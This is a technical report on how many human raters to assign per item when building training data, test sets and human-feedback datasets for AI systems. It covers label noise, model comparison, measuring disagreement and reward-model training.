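Wei and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues reached opposite conclusions from the same CIFAR-10H votes. Wei and colleagues trained models on the unfiltered photographs and measured accuracy, or how often the models named the right category. Models trained on majority labels did better than models trained on separate votes. Cheng and colleagues saw little difference on the full collection, where most photographs are easy. They then selected photographs on which at most 90% of raters agreed, turned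 the task into a series of yes-or-no questions, and scored the models on how well they predicted individual votes. On those photographs, models trained on separate votes did better.

It also matters whether a minority vote is a mistake or a considered opinion. Soft labels preserve real differences of opinion, but they also preserve mistakes that raters share. If three raters copy their answer from the same chatbot, the soft label shows complete agreement even if the answer is wrong.

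The company should store every vote, even if it trains on majority labels, because it can't recover the votes from those labels later. Cheng and colleagues wanted to run their comparison on ImageNet, but its creators no longer have the individual votes.

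## How many raters does a test set need?

The purpose of a test determines whether its items need more votes than training items, as dataset builders commonly assume they do. The company may want to know one model's exact accuracy, find out which of two models is better, or measure how well a model reproduces the spread of human opinion.

### What a noisy answer key does to a score

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and each label in the key is right with probability q. The model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If they make their mistakes independently,

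measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Here are the scores of two models when raters are 80% accurate and all items are equally hard:

| Votes per item | Accuracy of the key | Score of a 90% model | Score of an 85% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.7% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.4% | 80.9% |

All six scores are too low, and adding items would make them more precise without correcting the error. The order of the models is right in every row, although single labelling shrinks the gap from five points to three.

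If the company knows q from items with known answers, it can correct the score instead of buying more votes:

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

For a score of 74% and a q of 0.8, the formula gives 0.54/0.6 = 90%. The correction multiplies chance errors in the score by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and it fails if the model and the raters tend to get the same items wrong. A 90% accurate model can score anywhere from 70% to 90% against a key that is 80% accurate, depending on how many mistakes the model and the key share. For a score of 90%, the formula would put the model's accuracy at 117%.

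Errors in well-known test sets are common but rarely change rankings. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and 6% in ImageNet's. Correcting the labels left the rankings on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets unchanged. The order changed only when the researchers gave the mislabelled examples more weight and scored them with corrected labels. ResNet-18 then overtook ResNet-50, a larger image model, because larger models had learned more of the systematic errors in their training labels.

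*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similarly small effect on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models often misclassify. Accepting AI judges' suggested corrections to the labels moved the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points and barely changed the ranking. But the judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found there, so this is weak evidence that the original labels are good enough.

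### Choosing the better of two models

Dorner and Hardt ask how to divide a fixed number of votes among test items when the only aim is finding the better of two models. Both models give yes-or-no answers, and the company must choose its plan without knowing anything about the models. It labels the test items with single votes or majority votes, then picks the model that matches more labels.

Only items on which the two models disagree affect the gap between their scores. Suppose the models are right on 80% and 81% of items and err independently. The better model alone is right on 16.2% of items, and the worse model alone on 15.2%. With labels that are 80% accurate, the better model alone matches the label on 16.0% of items and the worse model alone on 15.4%, so the measured lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 points.

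Dorner and Hardt use this pair of models to illustrate a budget of 1,500 votes. When raters are 80% accurate, the better model scores higher about 65% of the time with one vote per item, 61% with three and 59% with five. The budget is too small to separate such similar models reliably, however the votes are divided. A 95% chance of finding the better model would take about 24,000 votes with one vote per item and 41,000 with three.

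Their theorem states that, for a large enough budget, one vote per item gives the highest probability of identifying the better model. The earlier comparison of signal growth supports the same conclusion, since three votes multiply the signal by at most 1.5, which is less than the required √3. But that comparison uses upper limits on the probability of error, and one limit might be looser than the other. The proof therefore uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of an unlikely average falls as the sample grows.

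Let x be the share of items that the better model wins, y the share that the worse model wins, and z the share on which they agree. After n items, the probability that the better model is not ahead behaves in the long run like

(2√(xy) + z)ⁿ

If x and y are equal, the base is 1 and more items don't help. The further apart they are, the faster the probability falls as items are added. For models with accuracies of 70% and 80% and raters at 75%, the base is 0.9967 with single votes and 0.9937 with majorities of three. Each majority label is more informative, but the company could use the same three votes to label three items, and 0.9967³ is 0.9901, which is lower than 0.9937. With 1,500 votes, the risk of failure under the formula is at most 0.7% with single labelling and 4.3% with three votes per item.

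To prove the general case, Dorner and Hardt track both rates as rater accuracy rises from one half. At one half, the votes are random and neither plan provides any information. They show that the advantage of single labelling then grows until accuracy is perfect, when a second vote adds no information. They also extend the proof to models and raters that tend to make mistakes on the same items, under conditions that rule out certain patterns of error.

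The theorem holds for large enough budgets, but it doesn't give a minimum size. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of every size. They checked it on almost five billion combinations of settings, with accuracies in steps of 0.01 and between 1 and 1,001 items under the repeated-vote plan. Single labelling was never worse, apart from differences of around one part in a trillion that they attribute to rounding.

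The advantage of single votes grows when a benchmark compares more models, because each extra rival is another chance for a worse model to come first. If the best model is 85% accurate and the rivals and raters are 75% accurate, one vote on each of 1,500 items guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of 17 models. With the same 1,500 votes split three per item, the same calculation guarantees this for only about three models.

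### When single votes are not enough

Dorner and Hardt name several exceptions, including tests meant to measure exact accuracy, where single votes give the most biased score, and tests with expensive items. The value formula applies in that last case too, because label noise shrinks the gap between two models by the same factor, 2q − 1. At p = 0.8, three votes per item are better than one when ρ exceeds 1.7.

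If the company already has both models, it can run them on many unlabelled items and buy votes only where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 5% of items, the better model is right on 60% of those, and raters are 80% accurate. A 95% chance of finding the better model then takes about 190 votes, whereas labelling every item would take about 3,800. But labelling only disagreements raises the cost ratio, because finding each one means preparing 20 items on average. If preparing an item costs a tenth as much as a vote, ρ is 2 per disagreement, and three votes on each are slightly better than one.

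Another exception arises when labels are less accurate on the items that the better model gets right. Suppose the better model is right on 60% of the disagreements, but raters are only 70% accurate on those items and 90% accurate on the others. The better model's share of matches is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%

so the worse model wins, and a larger test makes the mistake more certain. With three votes per item, the better model's share rises to 48%, with five to 51% and with seven to 53%. Five votes are enough to reverse the ranking. This could happen if the worse model had learned the raters' habits or had trained on part of the test set. It need not happen whenever labels lean this way. In the numerical check, single labelling still did better in two thirds of the settings where labels were more accurate on the items that the worse model got right.

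Extra votes don't help if the error comes from how the test was built. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong labels most often came from a rule that marked a response correct when it wasn't the better answer. In RM-Bench, for instance, a response shortened to fit a template may count as correct even though a more detailed response with a small flaw is more useful. According to the audit, pairs of nearly equal answers may also be acceptable for training, where noise averages out, but make poor test items. That seems too strict for ranking models, because random errors average out across a test too. Such pairs mostly waste votes, while a rule that consistently rewards short answers can change the ranking.

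A very small budget is not enough, even with the right plan. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that many human preference comparisons of generative models would need far more judgments than people typically collect. If users prefer one model's answers 52% of the time, it takes about 1,700 independent votes for that model to have a 95% chance of getting the most votes.

The theorem covers only questions with two possible answers. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of three or more, and suggest that taking the most common of several votes might then provide enough extra information to compete with single labelling.

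### Measuring the spread of opinion

Some tests check whether a model's probabilities match the way people divide on a question, such as whether a comment is offensive. The company then has to estimate a share for each comment. With k independent votes, the standard error of that estimate (its typical chance error) is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

where p is the true share. At 60%, this is 28 percentage points with three votes, 22 with five, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. Five votes can't reliably separate a comment that offends 60% of people from one that offends 80%.

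In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues simulated tests of this kind. They fitted probability distributions to the votes in five datasets: comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), texts rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries (D3code), and job-related tweets, which counted as two datasets because raters answered two questions about them. For each simulated item, they drew k rater votes from one set of probabilities. They drew model A's k answers from the same probabilities, and added some random noise to the probabilities for model B.

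The simulation compared the two models on four measures. Accuracy measures how often the most common of a model's k answers matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's answer shares and the raters', and KL divergence is another measure of the distance between them. Wins counts the items on which one model's shares are closer to the raters' than the other model's are. For each measure, Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest total number of votes that could show a statistically significant advantage for model A. The table gives the best k at that budget, with 30% noise in model B.

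| Dataset (possible answers) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 1 | 120 | 1 | 200 |
| DICES (3) | 1 | 80 | 20 | 300 |
| D3code (2) | 2 | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5) | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12) | 100 | 240 | 80 | 500 |

For accuracy, one or two votes were best on four of the five datasets, which fits the theorem. The exception has 12 possible answers, and the most common one gets only about 27% of the votes in the fitted distribution, so one vote is rarely enough to identify it. Model B's noise can also make a different answer the most common, and detecting this takes many responses. An answer with 70% support, as in the first jobs question, usually stays the most common despite the noise. In a separate simulation with one answer more common than the rest, the best k for accuracy rose from 1 with two possible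 answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

Test designers should not copy the large values of k directly into a test plan. On the 12-answer dataset, total variation needed only 250 votes, but at 240 votes per item that covers only one item. On the toxicity data, 1,000 votes at 120 per item cover eight comments. So few items are enough in the simulator because every item comes from the same distribution and model B has the same proportion of noise on all of them. A real model may handle insults well but miss sarcasm, and a test on eight comments can't show that.

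The models in the simulation also give more answers as k grows, so the results don't isolate the effect of extra human votes. With a large k, even a noisy model's most common answer is often right, which helps model B catch up on accuracy. The choice of statistic matters too. Confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight votes per item. Larger k widened the intervals but gave more significant results because it also increased the measured difference between the models.

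Korn and Welty, two of the study's researchers, later wrote in a summary that reliable results reflecting human nuance often need more than ten raters per item. This refers to measures of the spread of opinion, so one vote per item can still be best for accuracy. They recommend adding items rather than raters when the aim is to match the majority. They also say that about 1,000 votes in total can be enough, but in the simulation that figure applies to comparing a perfect model with one that has 30% noise, and two competing models are usually much closer. Homan and colleagues ran a related simulation with a smaller difference between the models. They needed between 200 and 10,000 votes to detect it from average errors, with 50 or 100 votes per item on six of seven datasets.

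Twenty votes may be enough for a rougher summary of disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how reliably votes reveal polarised opinion on an item, and found little improvement beyond about 20 raters. Some uncertainty remained even with very large panels.

### When the same raters label many items

The first simulation treated every vote as if it came from a new person. In practice, one rater labels many items and may be strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real votes instead of fitting distributions. For DICES, where all 123 raters judged every conversation, they drew one set of raters for the whole test. For toxicity, they kept raters together on the batches of 20 comments those raters had originally labelled.

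The table compares this with drawing raters separately for each item. "Vote shares" is the average absolute difference between the raters' answer shares and a model's.

| Dataset and measure | Separate raters: best k (total votes) | Same raters across items: best k (total votes) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, vote shares | 40 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) |
| Toxicity, vote shares | 9 (500) | 20 (1,000) |
| DICES, accuracy | 40 (5,000) | 40 (5,000) |
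| Toxicity, accuracy | 1 (500) | 1 (2,500) |

The best k for vote shares more than doubled on both datasets. It may be even higher on DICES, because the experiment didn't test any k above 100. On the toxicity data, one vote per item was still enough for accuracy, but the total number of votes rose fivefold.

The DICES result for accuracy conflicts with the earlier simulation, where one vote was best. Keeping the same raters can't explain the conflict, because the best k was 40 under both methods. A more likely reason is that the follow-up weakened model B by scrambling some of its individual responses instead of adding noise to each item's probabilities. The advice for accuracy is therefore less certain than the first study suggests, at least for subjective questions with many near-ties.

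The number of different people who label the test set matters separately from k. Suppose people vary in strictness, so that the share of comments each would call offensive has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If three people label the whole test set, their average strictness will typically be off by about 6 points, however many comments they label. With 100 people, it will typically be off by about 1 point, even if each comment gets a single vote. A company that uses single labelling should therefore spread the work over many raters, or its test may favour the model whose outputs best match the tastes of a few people.

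### Evidence for spreading votes over items

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, October 2026) favoured breadth even though it aimed to predict the full spread of votes. The study used conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each remark. Its model used some of the votes on one remark to forecast how all three raters would label the next.

They tested budgets that averaged from half a vote to two and a half votes per remark, and compared two ways of spending each one. One spread the votes as evenly as possible, and the other bought all three votes for some remarks and none for the rest. Spreading the votes gave better forecasts in all 15 combinations of budget and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

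In a separate test, Wen and colleagues measured how much votes on a remark help to predict another rater's hidden vote on it. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues, the first vote typically raised the probability given to the hidden vote by 79%, and the second raised it by a further 25%. On the logarithmic scale they used, the second vote helped 32% to 38% as much as the first on all three datasets.

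This supports collecting a first vote on every item before buying second votes. It doesn't show that one vote is enough to measure disagreement, because the panels had only three people and the alternative plan left some remarks with no votes. The task was also forecasting, not comparing two finished models, and a forecasting model can combine evidence from many remarks.

### Scoring a model against one rater at a time

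A company can avoid the bias of a noisy majority by defining accuracy as the probability that a model agrees with a randomly chosen rater. A single vote per item then gives an unbiased estimate. But even an ideal model scores well below 100% when people disagree, so the raw score is hard to interpret.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Survey Equivalence*, solve this by comparing the model with small groups of people:

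1. Hide one rater's vote on each item and measure how well the model predicts it.
2. Combine the votes of k other raters and measure how well they predict the hidden vote.
3. Repeat this for different raters and different values of k, and average the scores.
4. Find the k at which the group predicts as well as the model. That number is the model's survey equivalence.

In their example, people choose between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. On 70% of the pairs, 80% of people choose the cat. On another 20%, 90% choose the dog, and on the remaining 10% people split evenly. A model that always picked the more popular picture would agree with a random person only 79% of the time. The example model's average agreement of 74% is better than it sounds, because two people agree only 69% of the time.

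Resnick and colleagues used majority votes on 1,000 simulated pairs and found that the model was equivalent to 4.31 raters, with a 95% range of 2.88 to 4.81. An exact calculation from the same probabilities gives about 3, so much of the 4.31 figure is due to chance. The estimate is unstable because the curve for human groups soon flattens, so a small change in the model's score greatly changes the equivalent number of raters.

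The result also depends on how the human votes are combined. Resnick and colleagues prefer to turn them into a probability by looking at other items with the same votes. If two votes for the cat and one for the dog are followed by another vote for the cat 90% of the time, the prediction is 90%. This method makes the best use of the human votes when the score rewards accurate probabilities. With this method and such a score, the example model was equivalent to only 1.96 raters. A weaker method lowers the human groups' scores, which makes the model look better.

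On real data, the method's results varied widely between systems. A classifier that detects personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 7.63 raters, though with a wide margin of error. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to only 0.48 raters. For pairs of images from Reddit, knowing which had more net upvotes was as informative as asking 2.39 raters, even though hundreds or thousands of users may have seen the images.

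Survey equivalence needs more votes per item than a simple ranking does. With K votes on an item, one must be held out, so the largest group has K − 1 people. Three votes can show whether a model is better than two raters, but not whether it matches five. But the company doesn't need many votes on every item. It could collect ten on a random subset to draw the curve for human groups, and one on each of the other items to measure the models' agreement with raters more precisely.

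If the company only needs to know whether an AI judge can replace human raters, a smaller set may be enough. *AltRA-Test*, which uses three votes per item, recommends at least 100 items. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, and the extra items mainly helped to compare models.

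## How many raters should judge the human feedback that trains AI systems?

Comparisons of model answers are used as training data, most cost little to prepare, and the reward models that learn from them start out as capable language models. These are all reasons to collect only one vote per pair, and most early developers did so. Several public datasets released since 2024 have three or more votes per pair.

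### What developers have collected

OpenAI mixed single and repeated votes from the start. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), 5% of the questions went to five raters each, to measure agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI usually collected one vote per comparison, to get through more comparisons, but drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, were labelled by only one contractor each because of the cost.

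*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's raters chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. The person who asked the question was therefore the only one who judged the answers. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Meta's raters for Llama 2 also wrote the prompts for the answers they judged.

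NVIDIA then moved towards more raters per item. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked at least three people to score each answer, up from one in an earlier NVIDIA dataset, because their first tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from two crowd workers and two experts. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare actions by AI agents that might reveal private information.

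| Project | Votes per comparison | Agreement | Handling of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Usually 1 | 72% between raters | Gave raters feedback, dismissed the weakest |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly 1 | 73% between raters | Left it in the data |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 1 | 63% between raters and researchers | Dropped the weakest preferences |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1, from the prompt's writer | Not reported | Recorded how strong each preference was |
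| HelpSteer2, 2024 | 3 to 5, average 3.4 | κ = 0.39 before filtering | Kept the three closest votes, dropped about 10% of samples |
| MultiPref | 4 | κ = 0.27 | Kept every vote |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 3 to 5 | Not comparable | Averaged the three closest votes, dropped large disagreements |
| PrivacyAlign, 2026 | 2 to 6 in training, 3 to 5 in testing | 78% between raters | Added votes when there was no clear majority |

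Kappa (κ) measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The version in the table counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Both values come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the individual votes behind the two datasets.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher kappa for helpfulness scores, which rose from 0.465 at the start of the project to 0.791 at the end. Clearer guidelines probably explain part of the rise, but so does the filtering. If five raters guessed at random between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's five-point scale, but agreement after this kind of selection is still weak evidence of how accurate the raters are.

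### Three raters against one

In OpenAI's summarisation project, on pairs with enough shared votes, one rater made the same choice as the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters matched theirs 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect label would have matched their choices well under 100% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the researchers were no better than the raters, the formulas for agreement and majority voting would predict 78% for three raters, close to the observed 77%.

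The gain is still too small to justify the extra votes. Random choices would match the researchers half the time, so using three votes instead of one raised the margin over chance from 22 points to 27. That is a factor of 1.23, well short of the 1.73 needed when preparing pairs costs nothing. Three votes would beat one only if preparing a pair cost about three times as much as a vote. Two machine-written summaries of an existing Reddit post cost far less than that, so OpenAI's choice of single votes looks right.

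A reward model can also average out mistakes across pairs. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers found that their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it was trained on those workers' votes, with only one vote per comparison. InstructGPT's reward models predicted a rater's choice 72.4% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed (72.6%). That may or may not be close to the highest accuracy possible. At that level of agreement, a model that always picked the answer most raters preferred would match a random rater between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the pairs differ in difficulty.

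### Why close pairs are the hard ones

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it from a simple model of how raters choose. Each answer has a fixed value, and a rater adds a positive or negative personal bias to each value, then picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the formula gives the exact share of raters who choose the better answer.

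Few raters have biases strong enough to reverse a large gap, but many have biases strong enough to reverse a small one. Close pairs are therefore the hard items, with p_i near one half. Meta's results for Llama 2 fit this pattern. Its helpfulness reward model matched the rater on 80.7% of pairs where the rater called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the rater called the difference negligible or was unsure.

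Better models may make the problem worse. Anthropic's reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that two good answers tend to be close in quality. Agreement rates from older projects may therefore not apply when a company compares answers from its latest model.

### What majority labels do to the gap

Majority labels exaggerate slight preferences among raters, which widens the gap between scores in a reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise answer, A, to a more detailed one, B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score should be 0.41 higher than B's, and a reward model learns that gap if it fits single votes on many similar pairs.

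If the majority of three votes decides each pair's label, about 65% of labels favour the concise answer, and the model learns a gap of 0.61. With five votes, it learns a gap of 0.77, almost twice the true gap.

| Share who prefer the better answer | Gap from single votes | Gap from majority of three | Gap from majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
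| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

The single-vote column assumes that each vote is a random draw from the population, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes as an idealised assumption behind most reward models. The model must also recognise which pairs are similar, because developers normally compare any given pair only once. Anthropic's data suggest that this can work. When the researchers grouped pairs by the gap between their helpfulness model's scores, the share of votes the model predicted correctly closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

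Whether the exaggeration does any harm depends on how the company uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because it is used to pick out good ones. Majority voting keeps that order. Using three votes also multiplies every gap in the table by 1.5 to 1.6, which is almost the same as changing the units.

Units do matter in reinforcement learning, where the company weighs the score against the penalty for moving away from the original model. If A and B start out equally likely, the ideal result of training is

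odds of A over B = e^(score gap / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 1 and a gap of 0.41, the language model gives A 60% of the time, the same as the share of people who prefer it. OpenAI's summarisation project used a weight of 0.05, which would put the odds of A above 3,000 to 1. Training usually ends before that point, but the model can still almost stop giving the answer that 40% of people prefer, even when the reward model has learned the gap correctly. The company could offset the way three votes stretch the gap by raising the penalty weight by about half. It has more reason to worry if it reads the scores as probabilities, or mixes pairs that have one vote with pairs that have five.

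### Tests on reward models

A direct test would collect the same total number of votes in two ways, as single labels for many pairs and as majority labels for fewer pairs, and compare the resulting reward models. Hardly any published studies do this. The closest ones vary more than the number of votes per pair, or give one side a larger budget.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used extra votes to measure how strong a preference is. They trained a reward model on MultiPref to predict the preferred answer and to give a larger score gap to pairs where the four raters agreed than to pairs where they split. Over 30 runs, the new model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on one vote per pair. It matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

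Each of those pairs had four votes, though, so 70 pairs required 280 votes, compared with 100 votes for 100 single-vote pairs. The method therefore saves money only if preparing a pair costs more than collecting six votes. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a cheaper signal, asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight. This added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to write justifications and rate other qualities.

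Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and others on all the individual votes. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the majority-trained model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all votes. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. The differences on HelpSteer2 were smaller but in the same direction. These results fit the prediction that majority labels exaggerate the gaps between answers, but they don't show which model chooses better answers.

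Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model separately on the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per answer, and on HelpSteer2, which had at least three. The model scored 66.1% on RewardBench with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2. We can't tell how much of this 22.7-point gain came from the extra raters, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, answers from stronger models and much stricter checking, and Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all the annotations they collected.

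Results on filtering are mixed. OpenAI's summarisation researchers found that removing doubtful data generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. These findings are compatible if the unchecked pairs contained systematic errors, which more data cannot average out. Another vote from a trained rater may therefore be worth adding even if a pair of unknown origin is not.

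InstructGPT's developers also got more from each rater by asking one person to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which produces between 6 and 36 comparisons. The rater reads the prompt only once, so each comparison costs less. However, the comparisons overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them together as if they were independent. Training on all the comparisons from a prompt at once fixed this. With only one person ranking each set, the developers couldn't tell whether someone else would have ranked the answers differently.

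### Raters who change their own minds

People don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

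Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair and follows it with the same probability each time. By the formula for pairwise agreement, 68% self-agreement then means that one choice in five goes against that preference.

This also limits p, because two different people cannot, on average, agree more often on the same set of pairs than people agree with themselves. If self-agreement is 68%, the average rater can match the population's majority at most 80% of the time, and less if some pairs are harder than others or people have different tastes. A company that plans for p = 0.9 on close comparisons is probably too optimistic.

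The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A second answer of "about the same" would also count as a change, although it isn't a reversal. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information made a substantial difference, so the rate may be different for ordinary questions. A company could measure that rate cheaply by showing each rater a few earlier pairs again.

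### When disagreement is not error

Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree for understandable reasons. They counted raters as diverging on a pair of answers if they preferred different ones and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% and 15% respectively.

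They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. Neither length is a mistake. Other pairs differed in formatting, in how they interpreted a vague request, or in how they refused a request. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

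This is good evidence that a minority vote can be reasonable, but weaker evidence that the minority would vote the same way again. If four raters shared the same preference and each choice matched it 80% of the time, they would still split on 59% of pairs. Someone reading those pairs afterwards could find a difference in length or format to explain most of the splits. To separate differences in taste from inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the same raters twice and check whether they agree with themselves more than with each other.

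Discussion can also resolve some disagreements between raters. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. Some of the original disagreement probably came from one person missing a detail, although people may also give way to a confident colleague.

A majority label doesn't show the difference between these cases. It records the long necklace answer as better whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it, and an answer that wins on taste gets the same label as one that corrects a dangerous error. Extra votes can partly recover the difference. With five votes, a 3–2 split occurs 58% of the time when 60% of people prefer one answer, but only 8% of the time when 90% do. If the company also records who cast each vote, it can see whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. *Pairwise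 Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains on soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer, so its method needs at least two votes per pair.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, even when trained on every vote, favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, was better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

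### One assistant for people who disagree

One objection is that the assistant has to give some answer. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, always writing short answers pleases more people than any other fixed policy. In that case, the majority label is the right one to train on, and learning the exact split wouldn't change what the assistant does.

The reply works for a single fixed choice between two answers. But the assistant can ask what the user wants, or follow a preference the user stated earlier, and either could please most of both groups. Vote shares help the company find the prompts where this is worth doing, but they don't identify which users want which answer, and guessing can produce answers that users like less. In the memory study, when the researchers told the model to use personal information wherever possible, participants preferred the impersonal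 answer 49.3% of the time and the personal one 34.6%.

Majority voting also ignores who bears the consequences. InstructGPT's developers give the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, whose preferences they might want to weight more heavily. More votes from the general pool won't give that group more weight, so the company has to decide whose votes count before it decides how many to buy.

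### Everyday chat comparisons

For ordinary chat, prompts and answers are cheap, and raters often disagree when two answers are close in quality. The company should therefore spend most of its 3,000 votes on different pairs. If it copies OpenAI's 2019 design and gives five votes to 5% of pairs, it can label 2,500 pairs, 2,375 with one vote and 125 with five. It can use those 125 pairs to estimate how often raters agree, to within about four percentage points, and to see which kinds of prompt divide them. Giving every pair a single vote would cover only 500 more pairs.

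The company also needs enough different raters. About 20 crowd workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage, and fewer than 20 annotators labelled the pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 1,000. To test the effect of a narrow pool, InstructGPT's developers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of familiar raters' choices and 69.6% of new raters' choices. The drop is modest, but unlike the public, all of those raters had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions.

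A chatbot's own users can also vote on answers to their questions. A second vote from someone else is then less useful, because the user is the authority on what they wanted. The danger is careless clicking. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, detect it by taking the two answers from models of different strength. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

½ + η × (μ − ½)

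where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among attentive users, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Fifty comparisons are enough for a rough separation, without any repeated votes. But the method also gives a low η to a careful user who happens to like the weaker model's style.

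### Rare safety violations

A wrong label matters much more when it hides a rare and serious fault. Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers leak private information. Each rater spots 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain leaks.

| Rule | Votes | Leaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1,000 | 2.0 | 49 |
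| Majority of three | 3,000 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Two raters, either can flag | 2,000 | 0.2 | 96 |

Majority voting treats a missed leak and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed leak is worse, letting either of two raters flag an answer is better, because it misses fewer leaks than a majority of three and uses a third fewer votes. A specialist then has to check about 115 flagged answers.

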